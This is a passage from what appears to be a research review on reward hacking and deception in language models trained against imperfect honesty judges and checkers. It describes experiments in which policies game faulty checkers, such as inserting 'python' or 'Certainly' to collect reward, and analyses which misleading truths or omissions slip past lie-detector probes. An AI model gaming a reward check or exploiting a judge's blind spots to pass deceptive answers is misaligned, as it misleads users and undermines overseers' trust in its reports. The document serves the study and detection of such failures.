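The selection formula gives the same result for invisible errors. A redundant table brings no task gain and no penalty, so the exponent is zero and the odds stay where they started. A deception that the judge misses usually does bring a task gain, so its odds rise. Suppose the redundant table earned an extra 0.1 (for instance, because the reward also favoured longer queries). With β = 0.1, an error rate of 20% would rise to about 40%. These simulations have no KL term, so in them the rate would keep rising.

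For an honesty penalty, the sensitivity is |Δᵢ − λ(dᵢ − f)|, the absolute value of the net gain from deception. It doesn't show whether the reward favours the deception or honesty. Under judge S, omissions and misleading truths both have a sensitivity of 0.25, but omissions shrink by a factor of 12 relative to honesty, while misleading truths grow by the same factor. High sensitivity is therefore desirable only if the deception lowers the reward. The sensitivity is zero when the judge catches a kind of deception at the break-even rate. If the judge never catches it, the sensitivity is Δᵢ + λf, and the reward favours the deception by that amount.

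Nair and colleagues trained no language model, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran what amounts to a test of the case with no task gain. The experiment used three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a public set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass these tests every time, and they earn exactly what a correct program earns. Over 400 steps of GRPO without a KL term, such programs did not become a larger share of the rewarded ones. In the main model the share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and the trend was statistically indistinguishable from zero. (The classification relied on about a hundred extra tests per problem, which are themselves imperfect. A full audit of the main model's cases confirmed about 48% as real bugs.)

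On 9 of the 11 problems that most persistently rewarded wrong programs, the untrained models' passing-but-wrong programs already produced the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. Selection should produce this pattern when two variants have equal fitness.

However, in 12% to 14% of the groups with any passing program, every passing program was wrong, so all the positive reinforcement went to wrong code. A wrong program that passes may not earn more reward than a correct one, but it does earn more than one that fails. Likewise, training can make an undetected lie more common, even if the lie brings no gain on the task, when the policy's only alternatives on a prompt are lies that the judge catches.

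Where false answers did bring a large enough task gain, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's bug-finding experiments, they took over.

### Where the prediction can go wrong

The formula assumes that the kinds of deception form a fixed list, that each can become more or less common independently of the others, that the detection rate is constant within each kind, and that training runs long enough to reach the optimum. None of these assumptions is exactly true, and the resulting errors do not all bias the predictions in the same direction.

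The developer writes the list of possible kinds of deception, and a policy may find one that isn't on it. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, as one might guess, but OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language-identification software. A forecast based on a list of languages would have missed OLMo's method.

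As in Rad and colleagues' model, kinds of deception that the policy never produces can't grow. Very rare kinds can still become common, because the formula multiplies the starting share by an exponential function of the reward. If misleading truths started at 0.2% instead of 2%, they would end at 3% under judge S with β = 0.1, but at 30% with β = 0.05. The formula doesn't show whether a training run of realistic length would find so rare a kind.

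The formula's hardest assumption to defend is that each answer's probability moves independently, because a neural network produces all of them with the same parameters. When Egashira and colleagues' checker accepted any output containing the word "python", the model began to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number in a made-up output block, rather than just adding the word to its usual working. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly correct arithmetic. In both cases the reward was for a word, but the model learned whatever behaviour was already associated with it.

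Penalising fabrications might teach a policy to be more honest in general, which would also reduce misleading truths. Or it might teach the policy to avoid checkable falsehoods, which would make misleading truths more common than the formula predicts. Nair and colleagues made the two error probabilities independent by design, so their simulations don't help here. Either kind of spillover probably matters most early in training, since a long enough run gives the policy time to learn which deceptions the judge catches.

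If the detection rate is constant within a kind of deception, every omission has the same 60% chance of being caught each time the judge reads it. But a judge with repeatable verdicts always catches some omissions and never catches others, and the policy can move towards the ones it never catches. The average detection rate then understates the danger, because the exponential gives more weight to the wordings that escape than to those the judge catches.

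In the extreme case, every verdict is permanent, so each specific answer is either always flagged or never flagged. With the example's numbers otherwise unchanged, deception under judge S then ends at 64% instead of 26%, and just over half of it consists of omissions. Deception under judge R also ends at 64%, instead of 0.5%. Both judges permanently miss a fifth of the starting deceptions, and those are the ones that survive. R's 0.5% therefore depends on its errors being redrawn at random every time. If they are only spread evenly over the kinds of deception on the developer's list, R also has blind spots that the list doesn't describe.

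Real policies can't distinguish every wording that a judge misses, so 64% is an upper limit for this example rather than a forecast. But the calculation is a reason to divide kinds of deception into narrower ones wherever the judge gives the same verdict on repeated readings.

Detection rates may also change as the policy becomes more capable. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker working without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. A fall from 68% to 17% would cross the 35% break-even rate in the example, so a kind of deception that had been getting rarer would become more common. The study compared different models and did not follow one through training, so it shows only that such a fall is possible.

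False-alarm rates also vary. In the same study, the checker rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The policy compares answers to the same question, so the relevant *f* is the one for that question. With Δ = 0.3 and λ = 1, those rates would put the break-even rate at 79% for hard questions and 31% for easy ones. Even judge R would only just pass on the hard ones. A judge that looks adequate on average may therefore reward deception on the questions where honest answers are hardest to recognise.

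Lastly, most runs stop before they converge. Gupta and Joshi report in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the policy took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of the eight biases planted in a judge, and never exploited the other two. Rad and colleagues' equation for training with a KL term also predicts less movement than the formula does when bad answers are rare, because the reward then pushes the policy less strongly.

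Stopping training early usually limits the growth of deception in the judge's blind spot, but early results can mislead. Suppose the log-odds of every kind in the example move towards their final values at the same relative pace. Total deception under judge S then falls from 30% to about 13% a little before the halfway point, as the common, well-detected kinds disappear, and later climbs back to 26% as misleading truths multiply. If the rare kind moves more slowly than the others, the early improvement is larger and lasts longer. A developer who checks the policy with a trusted judge during the initial fall would see deception more than halved and might reasonably decide to train for longer. They could spot the problem by breaking the results down by kind, since misleading truths would already have risen from 2% to about 8% of answers.

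## Measuring the blind spots that agreement scores hide

Judges R and S from the worked example score the same on the usual measures of agreement before training, although training with one leaves 0.5% deception and training with the other leaves 26%. Suppose a developer has a trusted judge label a large sample of the starting policy's answers and compares those labels with each honesty judge's verdicts. Deceptive answers make up 30% of the sample and honest ones 70%. Both R and S catch 80% of the deceptive answers and pass 95% of the honest ones, so both agree with the trusted judge on 90.5% of answers.

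Some of that agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected if both parties kept their overall flag rates but chose at random which answers to flag:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

R and S each flag 27.5% of answers and the trusted judge flags 30%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.275 × 0.30 + 0.725 × 0.70 = 0.59. Kappa is (0.905 − 0.59)/(1 − 0.59) = 0.77 for both judges. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, and 0.77 is substantial by the usual rules of thumb.

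| | Deceptive answers | Accuracy | Kappa | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R or S, starting policy | 30% | 90.5% | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| R, policy trained against R | 0.5% | 95% | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| S, policy trained against S | 26% | 73% | 0.09 | 0.06 |

On the policy trained against it, S is slightly less accurate than a judge that never flags anything, which would score 73.6%. Even after training, kappa doesn't distinguish the successful training run from the failed one. R's kappa falls sharply because almost no deception is left to agree about, although R detects deception exactly as well as before.

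Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by *J* or by balanced accuracy, which is (*J* + 1)/2, because accuracy and several other common scores change with the proportions of the two classes. That solves the problem with R's kappa, but it doesn't help a developer choose between R and S before training, when both have a *J* of 0.75.

### Why the averages are misleading

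An overall detection rate weights each kind of deception by its frequency in the test set. Misleading truths make up 2% of the starting policy's answers, so S's accuracy would be 90.3% if it caught none of them and 92.3% if it caught them all. That range fits inside the 95% confidence interval of a test on 1,000 answers. The average therefore gives almost no information about how often S catches misleading truths, the one detection rate that decides how training ends.

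Training then makes the well-detected kinds of deception rarer, which reduces their weight in the average. S's overall detection rate therefore falls from 80% to 11%, even though its rates for the three kinds stay at 95%, 60% and 10%. A developer can use those three rates to calculate the average for any mix of deceptions, but can't work them out from the average alone.

### Uneven detection in real lie detectors

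Real detectors can be at least as uneven as S. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of lies that open-weight models told for different reasons and about different things. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested several probes (classifiers that read a model's internal activations) on four subsets of Liars' Bench. The results below are for a simple linear probe on an early layer of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, trained in part on 1,000 examples from Cundy and Gleave's dataset. The ranking score (AUROC), which Hopkins and colleagues also used, is the chance that the probe ranks a random lie above a random truth.

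| Kind of lie | Detection rate | Ranking score | Lowest possible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself | 91% | 0.76 | 16% |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 8% | 0.40 | 0% |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a question about hazardous biology or hacking | 96% | 0.64 | 33% |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 1% | 0.14 | 0% |

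The four detection rates average 49%, but none of them is close to that. If 45% of a test set came from each of the two well-detected kinds and 5% from each of the other two, the same probe would detect 85% overall.

Moustafa and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates, but the other two columns, detection rate and ranking score, give a lower bound. At any threshold, the probe flags a share *d* of the lies and a share *f* of the honest answers. It ranks every flagged lie above every unflagged honest answer, so the ranking score is at least *d*(1 − *f*), and *f* is at least 1 − (ranking score)/*d*. At its 96% detection rate, the probe therefore flagged at least a third of the honest answers in that subset.

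The same inequality shows that *J* cannot exceed the ranking score at any threshold. For denials of hazardous knowledge, *J* is at most 0.14. In the worked example, honesty earns more reward than lying only if the detection rate for a kind of lie exceeds the false-alarm rate by at least 0.30, so no threshold would make this probe adequate for these denials.

The information was there to find. When the team trained fresh probes on each subset's own data, after asking the model whether it had just been deceptive, the ranking scores at that layer were between 0.75 and 1.00. Nor did broader training data even out the detection rates. A probe trained on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best on any subset, and at the early layer it had the lowest average. (The team did not test these differences for statistical significance.)

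The lie-detector study that Hopkins and colleagues published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in August 2026 is much larger. It covers 12 settings designed to tempt models into lying, with about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families. A detector trained on models that denied they could handle ASCII art also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose, but detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

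Hopkins and colleagues also asked judge models to label each lie's type, but their list had no entry for omissions or misleading truths. A judge could count either as a lie but would then have to label most cases "other". Results broken down by those types therefore could not reveal a blind spot like S's.

### Measuring each kind separately

The selection formula suggests a procedure for finding blind spots before training:

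1. List the kinds of deception that the policy might use, including rare ones, and split any kind that covers very different topics or wordings.
2. Collect cases of each kind, together with honest answers to the same sorts of questions.
3. Run the honesty judge on all of them and report the detection rate dᵢ for each kind, with a confidence interval.
4. Estimate each kind's task gain and compare dᵢ with the break-even rate, f + Δᵢ/λ. If the task gains are all similar, the kind with the lowest detection rate is the one to check first.

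Suppose the judge catches 2 of 20 misleading truths. The estimated catch rate is 10%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 3% to 30%. This type of interval remains reliable for small samples and rates near zero. With f = 0.05, Δ = 0.3 and λ = 1, the break-even rate is 35%. The whole interval is below that, so 20 cases are enough to show that training would favour misleading truths over honesty.

They are not enough to show by how much. With the rest of the example unchanged, misleading truths would make up 41% of answers at a detection rate of 3% and about 4% at a rate of 30%. Estimating a rate near 10% to within five percentage points takes about 140 cases.

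Passing a judge also takes more than 20 cases unless its catch rate is far from 35%. If the judge catches three to eleven of 20 cases, the confidence interval includes 35%, so the result is inconclusive. Only two or fewer catches would put the whole interval below 35%, and only twelve or more would put it above. The lowest rate on a long list is also likely to be low partly by bad luck. If a judge really caught 80% of each of ten kinds of deception, and the developer tested 20 cases of each, the lowest result would typically be about 13 out of 20. It therefore makes sense to retest the worst kinds on new cases before drawing conclusions.

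Collecting rare kinds of answers by random sampling takes many labels. A random sample of 1,000 answers from the starting policy would contain about 20 misleading truths, so collecting 140 would require labeling about 7,000 answers. If the kind made up only 0.2% of answers, a sample of 1,000 would contain none about 13% of the time.

Leaving a kind of deception out of the test set makes the judge look better if the judge detects that kind less often than the others. Without misleading truths, S's overall detection rate would be 85% instead of 80%. The detection rate for the missing kind could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the test results would not show that it was missing.

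### Cases and labels

Developers can fill such gaps by prompting a model to deceive in a particular way, but prompted lies may be easier to detect than the ones that training produces. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, compared the two in *Did you lie?*. They fine-tuned models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and kept only the responses in which the model's written reasoning showed clear signs of the hidden belief. Three of the four detectors they tested were two activation probes and a classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated questions. These three had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the fine-tuned models.

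The Apollo probe, the best-known of these detectors, fell from a *J* of 0.70 to 0.04. A developer who tested it only on prompted lies might conclude that it was good enough to train against.

The behaviour itself could be harder to detect, even without fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues checked this by prompting ordinary models to keep the same secret about gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier did badly on these too, so the behaviour was probably the problem for them. The team's own probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning seems to have caused its decline. The team trained the hidden behaviour into models by having them imitate prompted examples. Reinforcement learning against a judge might produce lies that are easier or harder to detect.

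A fourth detector, a language model that read the subject model's reasoning as well as its answer, kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The researchers attribute this partly to having selected cases where the reasoning revealed the lie. They also describe a more general circularity, which is that nobody can prove a model is lying without first detecting the lie by some method. A test set of proven lies therefore leaves out the lies that are hardest to detect, and detection rates measured on it are probably too high.

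Labels can also err in the other direction. In Hopkins and colleagues' study, a GPT-5 judge with access to the ground truth reviewed the original labels and changed about 25% of them. For self-sycophancy, where a model judges a claim differently because it is presented as its own, it changed 46%. If a share *e* of the cases labeled deceptive are honest, the measured detection rate becomes (1 − *e*)*d* + *ef*. With *e* = 0.46, a judge that catches 95% of one kind of deception (*d*) and wrongly flags 5% of honest cases (*f*) would appear to catch only 54%. This is an illustration, since a changed label isn't necessarily a corrected one. An apparent blind spot may therefore be a labeling problem, and the easiest check is to have someone read the missed cases.

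The reviewing judge, GPT-5, was hard to validate for each kind of deception. It agreed with a human annotator on all 10 sycophancy cases and on 6 of 10 cases of deliberate underperformance in games. The confidence intervals for these agreement rates are 72% to 100% and 31% to 83%, so even this difference could be due to chance.

Thresholds need checking too. The original paper on the Apollo probe reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores for single words and word fragments, instead of scores for whole answers as the paper described. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate was 73.2%.

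### When the trusted judge has the same blind spots

Human labels are expensive, so the trusted judge is often another language model or a panel of several. This works only if the trusted judge and the honesty judge make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much models' mistakes differ. Nine models from seven families judged the logical relation between the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs. Each pair had been labeled by 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

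The measure of independence starts from the correlation between two judges' errors. Averaged over all pairs, this was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling then gives the effective number of independent votes among *k* judges:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. On the 319 items where all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. Adding judges from the same pool can't help much, because with this correlation the effective number of independent judges never exceeds about 2.6. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either. The average correlation between judges from different families was 0.389, and the three most correlated pairs were all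 from different families.

Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy, assuming that disagreement among the human annotators is a good measure of difficulty. The panel was tested on sentence logic rather than honesty, and some of the 51 items may be debatable. But the result is a strong reason not to treat agreement among models as proof that they are correct.

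Mistakes that the trusted judge shares with S distort the measurement of blind spots more than random mistakes would. Suppose S catches only 10% of misleading truths, and the trusted judge misses exactly the ones S misses. The trusted judge labels those answers honest, so only the 10% that both judges catch remain in the test set as misleading truths, and S's measured detection rate for misleading truths is 100%.

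### Testing whether errors are systematic

Measuring a judge's errors separately for each kind of deception finds only the blind spots that someone thought to list. Three further tests check for systematic errors without such a list. They are inferred from the definition of random error and are not established practice for honesty judges.

The simplest is to take the deceptive answers that the judge missed and ask it about them again. If its errors are random, it will catch these answers at its usual rate, which is 80% for R. S would catch only 51% of them, because five-sixths of the answers it missed the first time are omissions or misleading truths, which it catches less often than fabrications. In general, the expected catch rate on the second reading is

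*d* − Var(*d*) / (1 − *d*)

where Var(*d*) is the variance, across deceptive answers, of the probability that the judge catches them. Any shortfall below *d* therefore measures how uneven the judge is.

The second reading has to be a fresh sample, taken at a nonzero temperature or with a reworded prompt. A probe that always gives the same answer the same score will repeat all its errors, but the test won't reveal what they have in common. The closest evidence on how stable errors are comes from Kohli's robustness checks, in which at least the shared errors did not disappear. The effective number of votes stayed at about 2.2 when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the options or raised the temperature to 0.5. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9.

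A developer can also train a classifier on deceptive answers alone to predict which ones the judge will miss, using topic, length, wording or any other feature. If the errors are random, its ranking score on new answers will be about 0.5. For S, a classifier that knew only the kind of deception would score 0.84. Training a classifier on honest answers in the same way shows what triggers false alarms. A score above 0.5 on held-out data is good evidence of systematic error if the labels are sound, and the features the classifier relies on suggest where to look for it. A score of 0.5 is weaker evidence that the errors are random, since the classifier may lack the relevant feature or enough examples.

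The remaining test imitates the selection pressure of training. The developer samples *n* answers to each prompt, has the honesty judge screen them, and keeps the one with the highest reward after the penalty. A trusted judge then measures how many of the chosen answers are deceptive as *n* grows. With the numbers of the worked example:

| Answers sampled per prompt | R or S, one reading per answer | R, average of many readings | S, average of many readings |
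|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 22% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 16 | 63% | below 0.01% | 28% |
| 64 | 98% | below 0.01% | 73% |

With one reading per answer, the test can't distinguish the two judges. Both fail to flag 6% of deceptive answers, so a large enough sample will nearly always include an unflagged lie, which gets the highest reward. Averaging many readings removes the random misses. Deception then disappears under R, while under S it falls at first but rises once the sample is large enough to include misleading truths. A test that stopped at four samples would show S reducing deception by almost three-quarters.

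Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that gives another reason not to rely on small samples. The accuracy that screening can eventually reach depends on how a checker behaves when it lets almost no wrong answers through, and tests with few samples can't predict that accuracy.

### Detection rates change as the policy improves

A complete set of detection rates can still go out of date as training makes a model more capable. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and check one another's solutions without reference answers. In the comparison mentioned earlier, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but 17% of those by the more capable Qwen3-32B. The pattern was similar for nearly all the checkers and in all three subject areas.

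The researchers' explanation is that weak models make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. In a second analysis, visible mistakes became rarer as the models became more capable, which supports this explanation.

Using a stronger checker didn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each problem and kept those that a checker accepted. With strong solvers, the proportion of correct solutions rose by at most about 10 percentage points, and GPT-4o was little better as a checker than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. (They averaged over all accepted solutions and did not pick the best one, so this is not the screening test described above.)

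Cooney and colleagues found the opposite trend for lies. Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four detectors became more accurate as the lying model became more capable, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues' checkers had to find mistakes the solver had missed, whereas Cooney and colleagues' detectors tested for signs that a model's statement contradicted information it had. Three of the four used the model's activations or its answers to follow-up questions, and the fourth used its reasoning. The lies in this comparison were also all prompted, and the same detectors did much worse on the fine-tuned models.

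An honesty judge that sees only the final answer is more like the checkers in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, so its detection rates seem more likely to fall as the policy improves. Neither team followed a single model through training. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of a run. Before the run, a developer could get a rough warning by measuring the judge's error rates on the same kinds of deception in answers from a model more capable than the policy.

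## Judging which blind spots training will find: experiments with planted errors

Developers can use detection rates and task gains to estimate which blind spots a policy would gain reward by exploiting, but not which ones it will find during training. To study this, researchers take a checker that is always right and plant a known fault in it. They train the policy on the faulty checker's verdicts but score its answers with the original checker. If the policy does worse than in a run without the fault, the fault is the likely cause. Researchers can't make these comparisons in ordinary training, because a real judge has many faults at once and nobody knows the true score.

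### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. At each step the policy wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions. With a correct checker, both models improved from roughly 20% right to about 90%. The team sorted the training runs into four outcomes:

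- **Ideal:** the checker makes almost no errors at any point, and the policy learns normally.
- **Delay:** the true score lags behind the ideal run but ends near the same value.
- **Plateau:** the true score rises, then stops well short of the ideal run.
- **Collapse:** the true score eventually falls, sometimes to almost nothing.

The table gives the percentage of right answers on 500 fresh questions after training.

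| What the checker got wrong | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 | Ideal |
| Rejected half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Accepted half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejected right answers containing a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Rejected right answers without that marker | 85.1 | 84.6 | Delay |
| Accepted wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
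| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

The team says false alarms only delayed learning, which is a fair description of Qwen's results. But OLMo finished 13.5 points short when the checker randomly rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, and 8.9 points short under one of the formula rules. A longer run might have closed those gaps.

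Systematic false alarms do little harm here because the policy can avoid them by dropping the formula marker, after which the checker judges its answers correctly. Even the English-rejecting checker described earlier, which began with a false-alarm rate close to 1, only delayed training. But false alarms may do more than delay training if the policy avoids them by no longer admitting uncertainty, because that makes it less honest, whereas dropping a formula marker does no harm.

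The systematic missed errors were far more damaging. When the checker accepted near misses, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. Every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so GRPO had no reward differences to learn from.

A plateau and a collapse also leave the policy in very different states. Given 16 attempts per question, the "Certainly" version of Qwen still solved 90.0% of the questions, against 91.0% after clean training. The "python" version solved 4.0%. (Even the plateau may contain little new skill, since untrained Qwen got 53.3% right when the team sampled its answers at a lower temperature.)

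*J* would have been a poor way to rank these faults. A judge that accepts half of all wrong answers at random has a *J* of 0.5, but this fault lowered Qwen's score by only 3.4 points. A judge with a fault that depends on a rare word starts with a *J* close to 1, but Egashira and colleagues found that such a fault can still lead to total collapse.

### How common the feature is, and what comes with it

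The rules for "Certainly" and "python" are identical apart from the word. What differed was the behaviour that came with each word: ordinary working in one case, invented program output in the other. To measure this before training, the team defined the conditional advantage of a feature *t*:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) × Σ A\*(y), summed over the answers y in S_t

S_t is the set of the starting policy's answers that contain the feature. A\*(y) is the advantage of answer y, which is its reward from a correct checker, normalised within the group by GRPO. Suppose the model gets a question right 20% of the time, so the standard deviation is 0.4. If answers with the feature are right 30% of the time, C is (0.3 − 0.2)/0.4 = 0.25. If they are right 15% of the time, C is −0.125.

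The team then looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's answers. They trained a separate model for each of 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and for about a quarter of the 119 with a negative one. In each run the checker accepted any answer that contained the phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true score | What the model learned |
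|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | To use the phrase at each addition, with mostly correct sums |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Much the same |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | To answer correctly without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt and never answer |

Phrases that accompany good answers led to a plateau whether they were common or rare, because training on the task made them more frequent anyway. Phrases that accompany bad answers caused a collapse if they were common, but rare ones disappeared before they could do any harm.

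Gupta and Joshi summarise this result as a drop in score that follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name the two factors but don't multiply them, and the scores from the four runs don't follow the product. From lowest to highest, the products are −0.017, −0.008, 0.011 and 0.033, and the matching scores are 0.02, 0.89, 0.72 and 0.68. A developer should therefore look at the two factors separately. The evidence for where "rare" ends and "common" begins is also weak, since every phrase had a frequency between 5% and 15% and 18 of the runs stopped before their planned 300 steps.

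A rare deception can be unsafe to ignore even if a correct judge would punish it. In the arithmetic task, a wrong answer with the accepted phrase earns 1, the same as a right answer, so the phrase offers no advantage once the policy can do the sums. An undetected lie, however, keeps its task gain over honesty no matter how good the policy becomes at honest answers. In the earlier example with judge S, misleading truths start at 2% of answers, and a perfect judge would place them 0.7 below honesty. On these two measures they resemble "let me verify", but the selection formula predicts that they will grow to 26%.

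### Fewer errors, worse result

The team also halved one of the faults, so that the checker accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, rather than on both sides. This checker made fewer mistakes on the starting policy's answers, but training with it produced a worse policy, especially with OLMo.

The likely reason is that one-sided errors push the policy in one direction, while two-sided errors don't because they reward both guesses that are too high and guesses that are too low. By analogy, an honesty judge that overlooks both slight exaggeration and slight understatement might be safer to train against than one that overlooks only exaggeration, even though the second judge makes fewer mistakes, but no one seems to have tested this.

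A fault can also be intermittent. When the checker accepted "python" answers with 80% probability, Qwen began to collapse as before, recovered after about step 100, and finished below the ideal run. The selection formula would predict this recovery, because a right answer earned 1 on average and a wrong answer with "python" earned 0.8. Catching one case in five would often not be enough for a lie with a task gain, since the judge must reach that lie's break-even rate.

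The same fault had different effects on different policies. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote the word "python", so the fault involving that word had no effect on it. Tolerance for near misses made it collapse at every setting except the strictest, while the other two models only plateaued. The team suggests that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them taught it nothing.

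Faults can also interact. When the checker rejected English answers and accepted wrong answers containing "Certainly", Qwen again switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly" and was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely. To predict the result, a developer therefore needs to know what the policy tends to write as well as the judge's blind spots.

The main outcomes held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, though all of these runs used the same kind of sum. Occasional verdicts from a correct checker helped more against plateaus than against collapse.

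### How long discovery takes

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* covers faults that keep paying however well the policy does the task, as an undetected lie does. Its test environment, CHERRL, gives each answer the reward

clean score + α × bonus

The clean score is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the answer meets written criteria. A second judge sets the bonus to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. In the main runs, α was 0.5. The software recorded the two parts separately, so the researchers could see when the total reward rose but the clean score did not.

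They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of tasks, medical questions and instructions with explicit requirements. They tried four features on each set, one per run: favoured words, a warm tone, praise of the answer itself, and a rigid three-part format. They counted exploitation as starting at the first step where the average bonus was clearly above zero and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. Because any threshold for "clearly" and "common" is arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result.

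They also measured how closely each feature was tied to doing the task well during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had begun. If B means that an answer has the feature and T that its clean score is above 0.5, the odds ratio is

OR = [P(B | T) / (1 − P(B | T))] / [P(B | not T) / (1 − P(B | not T))]

A value above 1 means the feature is more common among good answers than poor ones, and a value below 1 means the opposite.

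| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Warm tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Medical | Favoured words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Instructions | Favoured words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Rigid format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

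Within each set of tasks, features with higher odds ratios had earlier onsets. With three features in each set, chance alone would produce that order in both sets one time in 36. Small differences in the ratio mean little, because the ratio for favoured words on medical questions varied between 0.79 and 0.91 across runs that differed only in α. The clearest result is that self-praise, which was much more common among poor answers, took more than 450 steps to reach onset.

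But self-praise did eventually catch on. In the arithmetic experiment, a negative link with good work made "let me verify" harmless. Here it only delayed the exploitation of self-praise, because the bonus never went away. An undetected lie is more like self-praise, since it also keeps its bonus.

The blind spots that training took longest to find also lowered benchmark scores the most. Without a bonus, training ended at 47.4 on the medical benchmark and 33.3 on the instruction benchmark. The self-praise runs ended at 36.1 and 23.7, well below the untrained model's 42.8 and 31.7. A developer who audited either run at step 400 would have seen little reason to stop it.

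Once the policy had found a feature, its use usually increased by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the rigid format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus. The researchers think this format was hard for Qwen3-4B to write. When asked for it outright, the model succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. A developer could run a similar test by asking the policy to mislead without stating a falsehood, or to leave out a damaging fact, and counting how often it succeeds. A policy that does so easily could probably exploit the corresponding blind spot quickly, but a failure would be less informative because training can teach the skill.

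The onset came earlier when the bonus was larger. Raising α from 0.3 to 1.0 moved it from step 133 to step 70 for favoured words on medical questions, and from step 316 to step 262 for the rigid format on instructions.

The policy never exploited two of the eight combinations: the warm tone on instructions and the rigid format on medical questions. The researchers suspect that both were too rare in those settings for the policy to come across, and that it might have found them in a longer run. They did not try one, so these two cases are weak evidence that a rare blind spot is safe.

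The clean score is a model's rating, unlike the arithmetic checker's result. On a small sample, the clean score differed by an average of 0.095 from ratings by two of the researchers. All eight results come from one policy and one judge model.

### Errors that follow the policy's own mistakes

Researchers chose the planted features in the experiments so far. A judge's errors can also depend on which answer the policy currently gives most often. This happens in self-rewarding training, where the policy answers a question several times and training treats its most common answer as correct. Suppose 70% of the answers give the same wrong number and 10% are right. Training wrongly rewards the 70% and fails to reward the 10%, so 80% of the rewards are wrong. That share grows as training makes the policy give the wrong number more often.

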